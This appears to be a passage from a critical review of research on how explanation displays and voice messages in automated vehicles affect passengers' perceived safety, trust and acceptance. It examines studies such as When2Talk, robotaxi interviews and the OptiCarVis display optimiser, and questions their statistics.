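The kind of information matters too. In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim, Yeo and colleagues used mixed reality to show displays to passengers in real cars on the road. The displays showed what the car perceived, what its software was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky traffic. Showing what the car perceived improved ratings of both trust and perceived safety, as well as usability and situation awareness, without adding to cognitive load.

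Atakishiyev and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that people prefer explanations in risky situations to constant explanations. Kim and colleagues conclude more narrowly in their abstract that a car could use its estimate of traffic risk to time explanations, particularly when passengers feel overwhelmed.

*Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025) concludes from road tests that passengers need to understand what the car is doing rather than why. Displays of what the car perceived worked better than attention heatmaps, which colour the parts of the scene that most influence the software. This seems to contradict Koo's experiment because the two studies divide "what" from "why" differently. Koo's drivers did worst with "Car is braking" and felt best with "Obstacle ahead". Koo's team counted "Obstacle ahead" as a reason, whereas a display that marks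 the obstacle shows what the car perceives. In both studies, people benefited from learning what was on the road.

Flohr (2023), in *Context-Based Prototyping of Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that researchers should test interfaces in a realistic physical and social setting. Barra, Flohr and Wallach (2025), in *Prototyping for autonomous driving*, describe a 2023 road test of this kind. Thirty people rode through a city in an electric minivan and tried three versions of a windshield display that showed different amounts of information. The graphics included boxes around detected objects and a status bar that counted the objects of each type.

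Participants strongly preferred graphics over the road view and felt they helped them understand and trust the system. Some found the graphics too distracting and wanted only general information about the system's state. Most wanted to see only objects that affected their ride, classified by hazard, and participants asked for settings to control what appeared. Barra and colleagues report that feedback on detected objects significantly improved acceptance and user experience, but this is not evidence that the feedback made anyone feel safer.

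A person secretly drove the minivan. The researchers told passengers that they were testing a new windshield and that the car still needed someone in the driver's seat for emergencies. The deception worked on 73% of them. But even passengers who believed it thought a human could step in, which may have made them feel safer. Someone alone in a robotaxi doesn't have that reassurance and might respond differently to the same boxes.

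### Passengers who want information all the time

Hartwich, Hollander and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Passenger Experience and Trust in Automated Vehicles Through User-Adaptive HMIs*, compared constant with selective information. (HMI stands for human-machine interface.) Fifty people aged 20 to 38 sat in the passenger seat of a simulator and took the same 7-kilometre ride three times. The driving was free of errors, and only the screen in the centre of the dashboard changed:

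- No explanation: a speedometer.
- Constant: the car's status, the traffic and signals it had detected, and a countdown to its next manoeuvre, throughout the ride.
- Selective: the car's status throughout, with everything else added only in nine complex situations, from ten seconds before each one. The full information was visible for 26% of the ride.

Before the experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust an automated car to drive safely. The researchers split them at the median rating of 65 into a lower-trust and a higher-trust group. During the rides, participants pressed a lever to show how uncomfortable they felt, and afterwards they filled in questionnaires.

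| Rating | Either display compared with none | Constant compared with selective |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety and comfort, after the ride | Better | Lower-trust group highest with constant, higher-trust group highest with selective |
| Discomfort, during the ride | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Trust, after the ride | Higher | No reliable difference in either group |
| Attractiveness of the display | Not applicable | Both groups preferred selective, the higher-trust group more strongly |

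The less trusting passengers felt safest with constant information but found the selective display more attractive. A designer who asked them only which display they liked would have chosen the one they felt slightly less safe with.

However, the evidence for this split is weak. Both displays helped the lower-trust group considerably more than the higher-trust group, which alone could explain why the displays' effect on perceived safety differed between the groups (p = 0.042). The difference need not mean that the groups responded differently to constant and selective information. Hartwich and colleagues are also inconsistent about which group's preference was only a tendency, naming the lower-trust group in the abstract but the higher-trust group in the discussion.

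To rate perceived safety, participants answered whether they had been sure that the car could handle traffic safely, which is close to a question about trust. Yet the trust questionnaire showed no sign that the groups responded differently (p = 0.46). A strong pattern would probably have appeared on both measures.

The lever data are better evidence for selective information. Discomfort peaked at intersections and when other road users were involved, and was almost absent elsewhere. Both displays gave the same information at most of the uncomfortable moments and reduced discomfort about equally. The constant display also gave information during the other three-quarters of the ride, when there was little discomfort to reduce.

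### When a voice should stay silent

Passengers can look away from a screen, but a voice interrupts them. In the *When2Talk* experiment, 41 people aged 19 to 30 wore virtual-reality headsets and rode as passengers in a simulated Level 4 car. At different times they watched the road, did a phone counting task with regular advertisement breaks, or watched videos on the phone.

One voice announced six events as soon as they happened. A selective voice announced one of them immediately, delayed two by 20 seconds and left out three. The researchers made these choices in advance, based on what passengers could already see and whether the information would still be useful later. After each event, participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. Each table cell shows the average for the voice that announced everything, then the average for the selective voice.

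| Event and activity | Selective voice | Interruption | Usefulness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 | 5.29 → 4.63 |
| Work zone, watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 | 5.05 → 4.71 |
| Emergency vehicle, counting task | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 | 5.88 → 5.56 |
| Later arrival, counting task | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 | 4.44 → 4.88 |
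| Blocked drop-off point, video | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 | 4.73 → 5.00 |
| Mild slowdown, video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 | 4.29 → 4.98 |

Over all six events, the selective voice reduced interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 but also reduced usefulness from 4.51 to 3.71. The loss of usefulness came from the messages the voice left out. Delaying a message made it less of an interruption without a reliable loss of usefulness.

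Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 and 4.96. People rated their trust in the decision to speak or stay silent, not in the car's driving. With the selective voice, trust was 0.50 points lower when people watched the road but 0.48 points higher when they watched videos. None of the six differences in trust was reliable on its own, but the differences varied reliably with activity (p = 0.002).

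People watching the road can see events for themselves, but explanations can still be useful because seeing a pedestrian does not tell them whether the car has detected the pedestrian too. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". People's pupils also widened more when the car stayed silent about events on the road. Wider pupils can be a sign of stress or mental effort, and the study did not measure anxiety or perceived safety.

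The more passengers already trusted automated cars, the more their trust ratings favored the selective voice over the other one (a strong correlation, r = 0.72). A calculation from the published figures suggests that a passenger one standard deviation above average in earlier trust would rate trust about 1.1 points higher with the selective voice than with the other, and a passenger one standard deviation below average would rate it about 1.1 points lower.

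Hartwich and colleagues found no such pattern for trust. Their selective display may have been easier to trust because it always showed that the system was working and added detail in complex situations. The selective voice in *When2Talk* did not mention a crossing pedestrian, a situation in which a doubtful passenger would most want confirmation.

A voice that spoke to people watching the road but was otherwise selective might work better than either. Combining the relevant ratings from the table gives it 2.89 for interruption, 4.32 for usefulness and 5.13 for trust. It would be the most trusted of the three voices and keep most of the usefulness of the one that announced everything, with fewer interruptions.

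This is only a hypothesis, since it was formed after seeing the results. It also assumes that each event's rating would stay the same in a new combination. That is doubtful, because both voices gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, yet people found it more of an interruption from the selective voice (p = 0.036), perhaps because they had become used to the quiet.

*Enhancing passenger vehicle interaction* also supports taking into account what passengers are doing. Explanations given in several forms at once gave busy passengers a worse experience than no explanation, but improved the experience of passengers with nothing else to do.

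A car could also learn when to give explanations. *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) collected data on when passengers want them, and Kim and Kim report that a model using the car's motion and passengers' physiological responses can find suitable moments. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) uses a simpler rule in a simulated prototype. Passengers can ask the car to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop, and it gives a reason when it cannot safely comply. A passenger who has asked for more speed and feels the car slow down will probably want to know why. The rule would not help a nervous passenger who makes no requests.

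### When the driving itself is reassuring

Careful driving may reassure passengers without any explanation. In the comfort-knob simulator experiment from *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, the 32 participants' comfort fell as the car cornered and braked, then recovered once it had stopped. A crossing pedestrian made no reliable difference to comfort when the car drove calmly. When it drove dynamically, the pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort, although the car braked the same way with and without one.

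Some participants said that timely braking for the pedestrian in the calm style had increased their trust. The researchers used a trust questionnaire only before and after the whole experiment, so these remarks are the only evidence of how that stop affected trust. Participants had also heard beforehand that the car might hit a pedestrian, which probably made a safe stop more of a relief.

What people saw did not fully justify their extra trust. The car stopped at a stop sign whether or not anyone was crossing, so its braking did not show that it had detected the pedestrian. A brief message such as "stopping for pedestrian" would have been evidence of detection, provided it came from the software that controls the car.

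The experiment included no explanations, so it cannot show whether calm driving makes them unnecessary. But it suggests that designers should try gentler braking before adding a display to make up for harsh braking. Testing both driving styles with and without a display would show how much the driving style and the display each contribute.

### What robotaxi riders say about safety

Participants in a simulator know that nothing can hit them. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) draws instead on 22 first-hand rides and on interviews with 18 people who had recently used robotaxis in Chinese cities. The interviewees were 19 to 29 years old, and 16 of them had used Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service.

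The interviewees disagreed sharply about safety. Some felt anxious because they had less control or doubted that the cars' designers had enough real driving experience. Others thought robotaxis were safer than human drivers because the cars drove cautiously, obeyed the law and reduced the risk of conflict with another person. Nearly all had used the same company's cars, so differences in the cars' safety are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Interviews cannot show which group judged the risk correctly.

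Avoiding conflict with a driver is also a kind of safety, and it doesn't depend on how well the car drives. A passenger could feel safer in a robotaxi for this reason while trusting its driving less than a human's.

Cautious driving made some riders feel safe, but over-cautious driving was one of their main complaints. Caution can therefore raise perceived safety while lowering satisfaction. Explaining a long wait at a junction might make it less puzzling without making it shorter.

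Riders liked knowing the route and price, but wanted clearer information about timing, operation and costs, and were unsure what to do in an emergency. Displaying boxes around pedestrians would not address any of these concerns. Kim and colleagues argue that explanations reduce anxiety by giving passengers a greater sense of control. Other researchers cited by Deng and He have proposed giving passengers actual control, with an emergency stop or a way to adjust the speed. For riders who are anxious because they cannot intervene, such controls may help more than additional messages.

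Explanations still seem useful when something goes wrong. Deng and He cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which detailed text helped keep passengers' perceived safety stable during incidents. This fits the earlier virtual-reality experiment, in which passengers felt much safer when the car explained why it had braked for a child.

### Taking rides and giving ratings

Apollo Go had completed 17 million rides by November 2025, according to Deng and He. Ride counts are an imperfect measure of acceptance, because people can use a service they dislike or live where a service they like doesn't operate. They still seem more convincing than a questionnaire, because customers spend money and put themselves in the car.

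Robotaxis are popular in China, but Braoui and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association in which most people were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. These findings are compatible because the populations differ and a fairly small number of customers can account for millions of rides. Among the 18 interviewees, 12 had taken five rides or fewer, and the two most frequent riders accounted for about 60% of all the rides, using the midpoint where someone gave a range.

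The interviewees first tried robotaxis mostly because the rides were cheap, friends had recommended them or they were curious. A display inside the car can hardly have prompted these first rides, because people book before they see it, but it could influence what riders tell their friends. Displays are more likely to affect whether people ride again, though fares, waiting times, pick-up points and the service area are likely to affect that too.

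People's intention to use robotaxis and their actual use can also have different causes. In a Chinese study by Wei and colleagues, which Deng and He summarise, intention depended on how well people expected the service to perform, how enjoyable it was and whether it was worth the price. Actual use depended on how easy they expected the service to be to use and on other people's influence. A display that people enjoy could therefore strengthen their stated intention to ride without leading to more rides.

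Ratings from customers also leave out people who have stopped riding. Suppose six of ten riders rate their perceived safety at +2 and four at −1, for an average of 0.8. If the four anxious riders never return, the average rises to 2.0 although nobody feels safer. A company could mistake the rise for the effect of a new display introduced in the same month.

A company could test whether a display brings people back by randomly assigning new customers to different versions and counting how many book again. Random assignment would make fares and waiting times similar across the groups on average. If 40% return within a month and a better display raises this to 42%, the company would need about 9,500 customers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large robotaxi service could run a test of that size, but a road test with 30 people would be too small. The company would still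 have to ask customers, including those who did not book again, how safe they felt and how much they trusted the car.

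## OptiCarVis: searching for a display that scores well on every rating

Most of the display studies so far compared a few fixed designs, which left nearly all possible designs untested. For example, a line along the car's path might work better if it were fainter or if the colours on pedestrians were switched off. A fixed design is also the same for every passenger, though some want constant information and others find it tiring.

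Jansen and colleagues built OptiCarVis to address both problems. A person takes a short simulated ride, rates the display, and then rides again after the software has adjusted the display in response. The researchers conclude that this method improves all the ratings together, "obviating the need for any trade-offs". If they are right, designers don't have to decide whether perceived safety, trust or acceptance matters most.

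### Sixteen settings and six ratings

Participants used their own computers to watch a simulated Level 4 car drive through a city, and they could not intervene. The windshield display had seven elements, most of them from the earlier Ulm experiments. The software could switch each element on or off and adjust most of them further.

| Element | What it shows | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Detection colours | Vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs the car has detected | Transparency |
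| Pedestrian symbols | Whether the car expects a pedestrian to cross | Size |
| Other vehicles' paths | Where the car expects them to go | Transparency, size |
| Own path | Where the car plans to go | Transparency, size |
| Sensor coverage | Blue spheres where the car receives data from outside sensors | Transparency, size |
| Hidden cars | Outlines of cars behind buildings | None |
| Status display | Speed, destination and time | Transparency |

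The seven switches, five transparency settings and four size settings make 16 in total, and the switches alone allow 128 combinations. Jansen and colleagues fixed the colours and positions so that the software could not make elements overlap or give them an unintended meaning, for example by colouring one orange so that it looked like a warning.

The search had six goals: high perceived safety, trust, predictability, acceptance and visual appeal, and low cognitive load, all on the common scale from −1 to +1.

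### How the software picks the next display

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The participant takes a 33-second ride with one version of the display.
2. The participant gives the six ratings.
3. The software updates a statistical model of how the settings affect the ratings.
4. The software uses the model to choose the settings for the next ride.

The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the ratings of any possible display from those already collected and gives a range of uncertainty for each prediction. It assumes that displays with similar settings will get similar ratings, so its predictions are more certain for displays similar to ones the person has already rated.

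OptiCarVis chooses the next display using a measure of how much a new set of ratings would improve on the existing ones. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2020) describes this measure. Hypervolume is the size of the region that the designs on the Pareto front dominate, measured from a reference point that represents poor ratings. It is an area when there are two goals and a six-dimensional volume when there are six.

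Suppose the goals are perceived safety and trust, and the reference point is (0, 0). One display scores (0.8, 0.4) and another scores (0.5, 0.7). The first covers a rectangle of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the second covers 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The rectangles overlap by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so together they cover 0.32 + 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.47.

A third display scores (0.7, 0.6). It fills part of the gap between the other two, even though it isn't the best on either goal. Together, the three cover 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.51, so adding the third raises the hypervolume by 0.04.

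A display's ratings are not known in advance, so the software averages the possible improvements, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the model predicts that one candidate is equally likely to score (0.7, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.3). The first outcome would add 0.04, while the second would add nothing because the display at (0.8, 0.4) scores higher on both ratings. The expected improvement is 0.02. Another candidate that was certain to score (0.55, 0.65) would add only 0.0125, so the software would try the riskier one. OptiCarVis estimates these averages from 512 random draws from the model's predictions.

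With hypervolume, unlike with the weighted averages in the invented example of five displays, the length of a questionnaire's scale does not affect which display looks best, because stretching one scale multiplies every area by the same factor. The choice of reference point does affect it. A display that scored (0.9, −0.2) would add nothing with a reference point of (0, 0), because its trust score is below zero. With a reference point of (−1, −1), it would add 0.08, twice as much as the balanced display at (0.7, 0.6). Daulton and colleagues leave this choice to the decision-maker, who can therefore influence how much weight the search gives extreme designs.

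The search produces a Pareto front for each person, which may contain several displays.

### Cold starts, warm starts and the comparison groups

Jansen and colleagues assigned 117 people in the United States to six groups:

- No display (21 people).
- Expert design (19): everyone saw the average of designs by eight specialists in car interfaces.
- Own design (19): each person adjusted the 16 settings with checkboxes and sliders while watching a preview.
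- Cold start (18): the software began with five random displays and then chose ten more using the model.
- Expert-informed warm start (22): the software began with a rating of the expert design and then chose ten displays.
- User-informed warm start (18): the software began with the person's own design and rating, and then chose ten displays.

A warm start replaces the random rides with information about a design that is probably reasonable. The researchers expected the user-informed version to work best, but found no significant differences between the three optimiser groups. In a later three-day study, Colley and colleagues found that a warm start shortened the search but did not produce better designs. With an expert-informed start, the software made about 95% of its first-day improvement in hypervolume within roughly seven rides.

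The expert design was a weaker comparison than its name suggests because it averaged the choices of eight experts. They had switched on an average of 5.6 of the seven elements, and only two had switched on all seven. But most of the experts had switched on each element, so the averaged design included all seven. Participants in this group saw a busier display than six of the eight experts had wanted. The experts said the averaged settings were within an acceptable range, but a design by one expert, or one that all eight had agreed on together, might have scored better.

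People who made their own designs also switched on most elements and preferred them more opaque. Jansen and colleagues suggest that these participants tried everything out of curiosity. They could preview their designs for up to eight minutes but could not revise them after a full ride, whereas people in the optimiser groups could respond to each display they experienced.

### What the ratings showed

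The table gives the average ratings for each group. The researchers did not ask people without a display about acceptance or visual appeal.

| Group | Perceived safety, −3 to +3 | Trust, 1 to 5 | Predictability, 1 to 5 | Cognitive load, 1 to 20 | Acceptance, 1 to 7 | Visual appeal, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 0.44 | 3.36 | 3.08 | 8.95 | – | – |
| Expert design | −0.25 | 3.04 | 3.10 | 9.76 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
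| Own design | −0.70 | 3.47 | 3.38 | 9.03 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Cold start | 1.32 | 3.94 | 4.03 | 6.71 | 5.31 | 5.09 |
| Expert-informed start | 0.95 | 3.95 | 3.84 | 6.12 | 5.17 | 5.16 |
| User-informed start | 0.74 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 6.72 | 5.04 | 5.00 |

Jansen and colleagues found that the cold-start group felt significantly safer than the expert-design and own-design groups (both p < 0.001). It also reported significantly higher trust than the expert-design group (p < 0.001), but its trust was not significantly higher than the own-design group's. All three optimiser groups reported significantly lower cognitive load than the expert-design and own-design groups.

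The abstract lists acceptance among the ratings that improved significantly, but the test across the five groups with a display gave p = 0.073. The paper's conclusion correctly says that acceptance did not differ. Visual appeal did not differ significantly either (p = 0.277).

The optimiser also had a smaller advantage over no display. Only predictability was significantly higher than in the no-display group, and only for the cold start (p = 0.001) and the expert-informed start (p = 0.04). The cold start had better averages than no display on all four shared ratings, but the differences in perceived safety, trust and cognitive load could be due to chance.

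The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The cold-start group rated perceived safety 0.88 points higher than the group with no display, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, and groups of about 20 people are large enough to detect only bigger differences reliably. Jansen and colleagues aimed for at least 111 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they calculated this number for repeated measurements. Comparing six separate groups with one rating per person would take about 320 participants for the same chance.

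People without a display felt safer, on average, than those who saw the expert design or their own design. The optimiser's large lead over these two groups in perceived safety is therefore partly due to their low scores. The group without a display would have matched or beaten the expert-design group on all four shared ratings if its predictability score had been 0.02 points higher.

The averages also show a possible conflict between goals. People who designed their own display trusted the car slightly more than those with no display (3.47 against 3.36) and found it more predictable, but they felt much less safe (−0.70 against 0.44). None of these differences was significant.

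Under the dominance rule, the group averages leave the cold start and the expert-informed start on the front. The cold start dominates the user-informed start, although its advantage in cognitive load is only 0.01 points. It does not dominate the expert-informed start, which did better on trust, cognitive load and visual appeal. Each person in a group saw different displays, so a group's average does not describe a single design. The differences between the groups are also small enough to be chance.

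### Several ratings from each optimiser user

People in the optimiser groups rated many displays. To compare them with the other groups, the researchers used the ratings of every display on each person's Pareto front, so the main tests include 366 ratings from 117 people. The 59 people outside the optimiser groups should have contributed one rating each, which leaves about 307 ratings from the 58 optimiser users, or just over five per person.

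This makes the p-values too small. The tests treat all the ratings as independent, but five ratings from one generally trusting person are weaker evidence than one rating from each of five people. A cautious recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations, counting each person once, gives p-values of about 0.006 for the cold start's lead over the expert design in perceived safety and 0.02 for its lead in trust. After correction for the 15 possible pairs of groups, these become about 0.09 and 0.3. The true values are probably lower, because five ratings give more information about a person than one. But the evidence for higher trust is much less certain than the published p-value suggests.

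Using only displays on the front also gives the optimiser an advantage, because the front excludes many of a person's lowest ratings. In the other groups, each person's only rating counts, however low it is. Even if every display were equally good, random variation would tend to make the ratings on the front higher than a single rating.

The group averages are also biased in the other direction, because the most satisfied people count least in them. Someone who gives a display perfect scores has only that display on their front, along with any others that also got perfect scores, while someone who is never fully satisfied may have six or seven. This may help explain why the user-informed start had the most people with perfect scores but the lowest perceived safety of the three optimiser groups.

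Comparing one final display per person would avoid most of these problems. All participants ended with a three-minute ride on a new route, which Jansen and colleagues cite as evidence that the optimised displays also worked in new situations. But that ride could have provided at most one of the roughly five ratings per optimiser user, and most of the others came from 33-second rides on a familiar route. The three-day study used the same procedure on its first day, and Colley and colleagues describe that day's ratings as close across all conditions.

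### Repeated exposure

Optimiser users took the same short ride 10 or 15 times, while the other groups took only the three-minute ride. Someone who has watched the car handle a roundabout ten times without trouble has good reason to feel calmer on the next ride, regardless of what the windshield displays.

During the search, perceived safety rose by about 0.1 points per ride in all three optimiser groups, while trust rose by 0.05 to 0.08 and cognitive load fell by 0.11 to 0.37. These trends could mean that the software was finding better displays, but familiarity with the route could also produce them. The number of rides accounted for only 2% to 9% of the variation in these and the other ratings.

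At the start of the search, the fitted trend lines for perceived safety are above 0.2 in all three groups, well above the averages for the expert design (−0.25) and people's own designs (−0.70). In the cold-start group, the first five displays were random, so the optimiser cannot have caused the early lead there. One possible reason is that people found 33 seconds of driving less worrying than three minutes. Another is that a random display has about half of its elements switched on, whereas the expert design had all seven.

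Familiarity probably doesn't explain everything, because people who made their own designs watched a looping preview of the drive for up to eight minutes and still felt the least safe. But they were adjusting sliders as they watched, so they may have paid little attention to how well the car drove.

Expectations may also have raised the ratings. The researchers did not explain the optimisation process, but they told people in the optimiser groups that the car "will adapt its design based on your feedback". They may therefore have expected each display to be better than the last and rated it higher. To show how much the search itself contributed, a study could give another group the same instructions and 15 rides with random displays, then analyse their ratings in the same way.

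### Twelve people with perfect scores

The best evidence that the goals need not conflict comes from 12 optimiser users who gave perfect scores on all six ratings. According to those ratings, they did not have to give up one goal for another. Three were in the cold-start group, four in the expert-informed group and five in the user-informed group. Jansen and colleagues report 57 optimiser users in total, although the group sizes add up to 58.

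To give perfect scores, they had to disagree with the two reversed statements about predictability and choose the lowest possible rating for mental effort, so they had not simply ticked the highest number throughout.

But perfect scores may hide differences between displays, a problem called a ceiling effect. If a person feels slightly safer with one display and trusts the car slightly more with another, but gives both displays the highest score on both ratings, the ratings will show no conflict. A scale that extends higher, or a question asking which of two displays made the person feel safer, might reveal the difference.

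The rule for ending the search makes the perfect scores harder to interpret. The search stopped early only if a person gave perfect ratings, in one round according to the description of the method but in two consecutive rounds according to the results section. If the second version is right, these 12 people may have given perfect scores to two different displays. That would mean either several displays suited them equally well or they had stopped noticing the differences.

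Giving perfect ratings also shortened the session. Participants received a fixed payment of £7 for a session of up to 50 minutes. The instructions said that the rides would continue until the car had settled on a design, so a bored participant could have guessed that high ratings would let them finish sooner. There is no direct sign that anyone inflated their ratings for this reason, and the researchers included attention checks.

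### Signs of conflict in everyone else's ratings

Most people who used the optimiser never gave perfect scores, and the number of displays on their fronts suggests that their ratings conflicted. If the 12 people who did give perfect scores had one or two displays each on their fronts, the other 46 must have had about six each. A person with six differently rated displays on the front cannot have had one that was best on every rating.

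Some of this conflict is probably noise. A person who rates the same display twice may well rate it slightly higher for trust and slightly lower for visual appeal the second time, and both sets of ratings could then be on the front. If the six ratings were unrelated, about nine out of ten displays would be on the front by chance. If the ratings always rose and fell together, only one display would be, apart from ties. About six out of 10 to 15 displays were on the front, which suggests that the ratings partly agreed.

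The number of displays also does not show how large the conflicts were. A person might have to give up a barely noticeable amount of visual appeal for a large gain in perceived safety, and most designers would not worry about that. To find out, researchers could calculate how far each person's final display falls short of that person's best score on each goal. They could also repeat some displays during the search without telling participants, to measure how much the ratings vary by chance.

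A graph of the fronts would have helped too. A front shows only six ratings, so 15 small scatter plots would cover every pair of goals, and a single plot of perceived safety against trust for each person would show whether the two conflicted. Jansen and colleagues decided not to include a graph. They explain that 16 dimensions are hard to draw, and that even five levels for each of the nine transparency and size settings would give nearly two million (5⁹) combinations. Both reasons concern the settings, which a graph of the fronts would not need to show.

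Average ratings cannot replace such a plot. In the hypervolume example, the three displays average 0.67 for perceived safety and 0.57 for trust. These averages look good but don't show that the display with the highest trust has the lowest perceived safety. The researchers have released anonymised data, so others may be able to draw the missing plots.

### Conflicts between people

Personal displays can reduce conflicts between different people's preferences, even if some people must still trade one goal against another. Participants' written comments differed so much that no single display would have suited them all. One rider felt "more comfortable" when seeing less of what the car was "thinking", and another felt overwhelmed when people, vehicles and signs were all highlighted. But seven comments praised the highlighting of pedestrians and vehicles, and four people were concerned when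 elements such as the blue spheres disappeared between rides.

The comments about missing spheres also show a drawback of the search itself. To learn what a passenger likes, the software has to try removing parts of the display, and the passenger may wonder whether the car has lost a function. This would probably be more worrying in a real car than in a simulation.

Many elements were switched off in the displays on optimiser users' Pareto fronts, especially after a cold start. The starting point is a simpler explanation for this than passengers feeling better with less on the windshield, although the result fits both. A random display has about half of its elements switched off, and ten further rides give the software little chance to test whether each one should return. The displays that people designed themselves had most elements on, but those people had not yet learned from a full ride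 what they could do without. How often the software switched off an element, and whether the ratings then rose, would be better evidence of what people preferred.

### Perfect displays and deserved trust

The displays in this study highlighted every relevant object and made no mistakes, although the instructions said only that the car "attempts to assess the situation", to make participants think that errors were possible. In other experiments, people became less comfortable and less confident in the driving when the car's explanations were wrong. This study removed that conflict, one of the clearest found in those experiments, because showing more could not reveal any mistakes.

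In a real car, the software would have to deal with that conflict, and its goals would push it towards hiding errors. Suppose the detection colours sometimes miss a cyclist, and a passenger who notices gives lower ratings for trust and perceived safety. The optimiser would learn that ratings are higher with the colours switched off. The car would still miss cyclists, but the passenger would no longer see the misses. Every rating could improve while trust moved further from the level the car's performance justified.

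None of the six goals would reveal this problem. Researchers could test for it by running the search with two cars, one that detects objects reliably and one that does not, and checking whether passengers end up trusting both equally. A simpler safeguard would be to keep certain information, such as a warning that the car's sensors are impaired, outside the optimiser's control.

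## How the ratings change over several days of use

OptiCarVis users rated their displays in one session of at most 50 minutes, but a commuter might see the same display hundreds of times. People may find graphics reassuring on the first ride and boring by the tenth, and their perceived safety, trust and acceptance may change at different speeds. Colley and colleagues examined this by extending the OptiCarVis procedure to three days.

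### Continuing or stopping the optimiser after day one

The 74 participants started in the same six groups, with the same search, as in the one-day experiment. After day one, the researchers randomly split everyone who had a display into two groups. For the continuing group, the software adjusted the display once a day based on the previous day's ratings. The frozen group kept the display they had at the end of day one. Both groups took one three-minute ride on day two and another on day three.

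The table shows the continuing group's averages. The last two columns show each change as a share of its scale's length, so that the scales can be compared. For example, a rise of 0.7 points in perceived safety is 12% of the six-point range from −3 to +3.

| Rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Change from day 1 to 2 | Change from day 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, −3 to +3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +12% | +2% |
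| Cognitive load, 1 to 20 (lower is better) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | −13% | −3% |
| Usefulness, 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 | +8% | +3% |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | +5% | +5% |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 | +5% | +5% |
| Predictability, 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | +8% | +8% |
| Visual appeal, 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | +2% | +3% |

(The percentages use the published changes, which differ slightly from the rounded averages.)

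Over the three days, perceived safety rose by 13% of its scale and trust by 10%. Almost all of the gain in perceived safety came on day two, while trust and satisfaction each rose by equal amounts on days two and three. Colley and colleagues describe the early gains in perceived safety, cognitive load and usefulness as novelty-like, and the steadier gains in the other ratings as sustained.

### How much the continued search contributed

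The continuing group gave better ratings than the frozen group on all seven measures (p < 0.001 for each). Averaged over the three days, its ratings were 6.29 for usefulness, 6.13 for satisfaction and 5.97 for visual appeal, compared with the frozen group's 4.93, 4.59 and 4.83. These differences are between 19% and 26% of the scale.

However, the averages include day one, before the two groups were treated differently. A better test is whether the groups' ratings changed differently from day to day.

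| Rating | Did the groups change differently? |
|---|---|
| Visual appeal | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Usefulness | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Cognitive load | Yes (p = 0.021) |
| Satisfaction | Yes (p = 0.027) |
| Perceived safety | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Predictability | Not reliably (p = 0.07, calculated from the published statistics) |
| Trust | Not reliably (p = 0.08, calculated in the same way) |

The overall difference between the groups was among the largest for trust, but there is only weak evidence that this difference grew over the days. This could happen if the continuing group trusted the car more from the start. Colley and colleagues describe the day-one ratings as close, but they give exact daily averages only for the continuing group. The evidence that continued optimisation raised trust is therefore weaker than the evidence that it kept displays useful and attractive.

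In the frozen group, perceived safety hardly changed over the three days, while usefulness and visual appeal fell sharply. Both had started only slightly below the continuing group's ratings. Assuming they started 0.3 points lower, the three-day averages imply that usefulness fell from 5.6 on day one to about 4.6 on the later days, and visual appeal from 5.5 to about 4.5, each a drop of about a sixth of the scale.

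The displays made no mistakes and the route was the same each day, so people may have stopped needing the information. Someone who has learned that the car detects every pedestrian can still feel safe without wanting a symbol above each one. This result is the study's best sign that perceived safety and acceptance can diverge, because the same people rated the same display throughout.

The continuing group's perceived safety rose by 0.7 points between two days, a surprisingly large gain for a single adjustment. During the search in the one-day experiment, it rose by only about 0.1 points per ride. Familiarity with the car cannot fully explain the gain, because the frozen group took the same rides and felt no safer. People may have liked seeing the display change in response to their ratings, whether or not the new version was better.

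Answers to some additional questions fit this idea. The continuing group felt more strongly that the design was their own (6.00 out of 7, against 3.80 in the frozen group), although only about 15 people gave complete answers. Adding a group whose display changed at random each day would show how much of the benefit came from better designs and how much from change itself.

### Why different time courses are weak evidence of separate goals

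Perceived safety can level off while trust keeps rising even if both ratings reflect a single attitude, so this pattern alone does not show that they are separate. Suppose a passenger's general confidence in the car rises from 50 to 70 to 90 over three days. If the passenger chooses "relaxed" whenever confidence is above 60, but agrees with "I can rely on the system" only when it is above 80, the perceived safety rating will rise on day two and the trust rating on day three.

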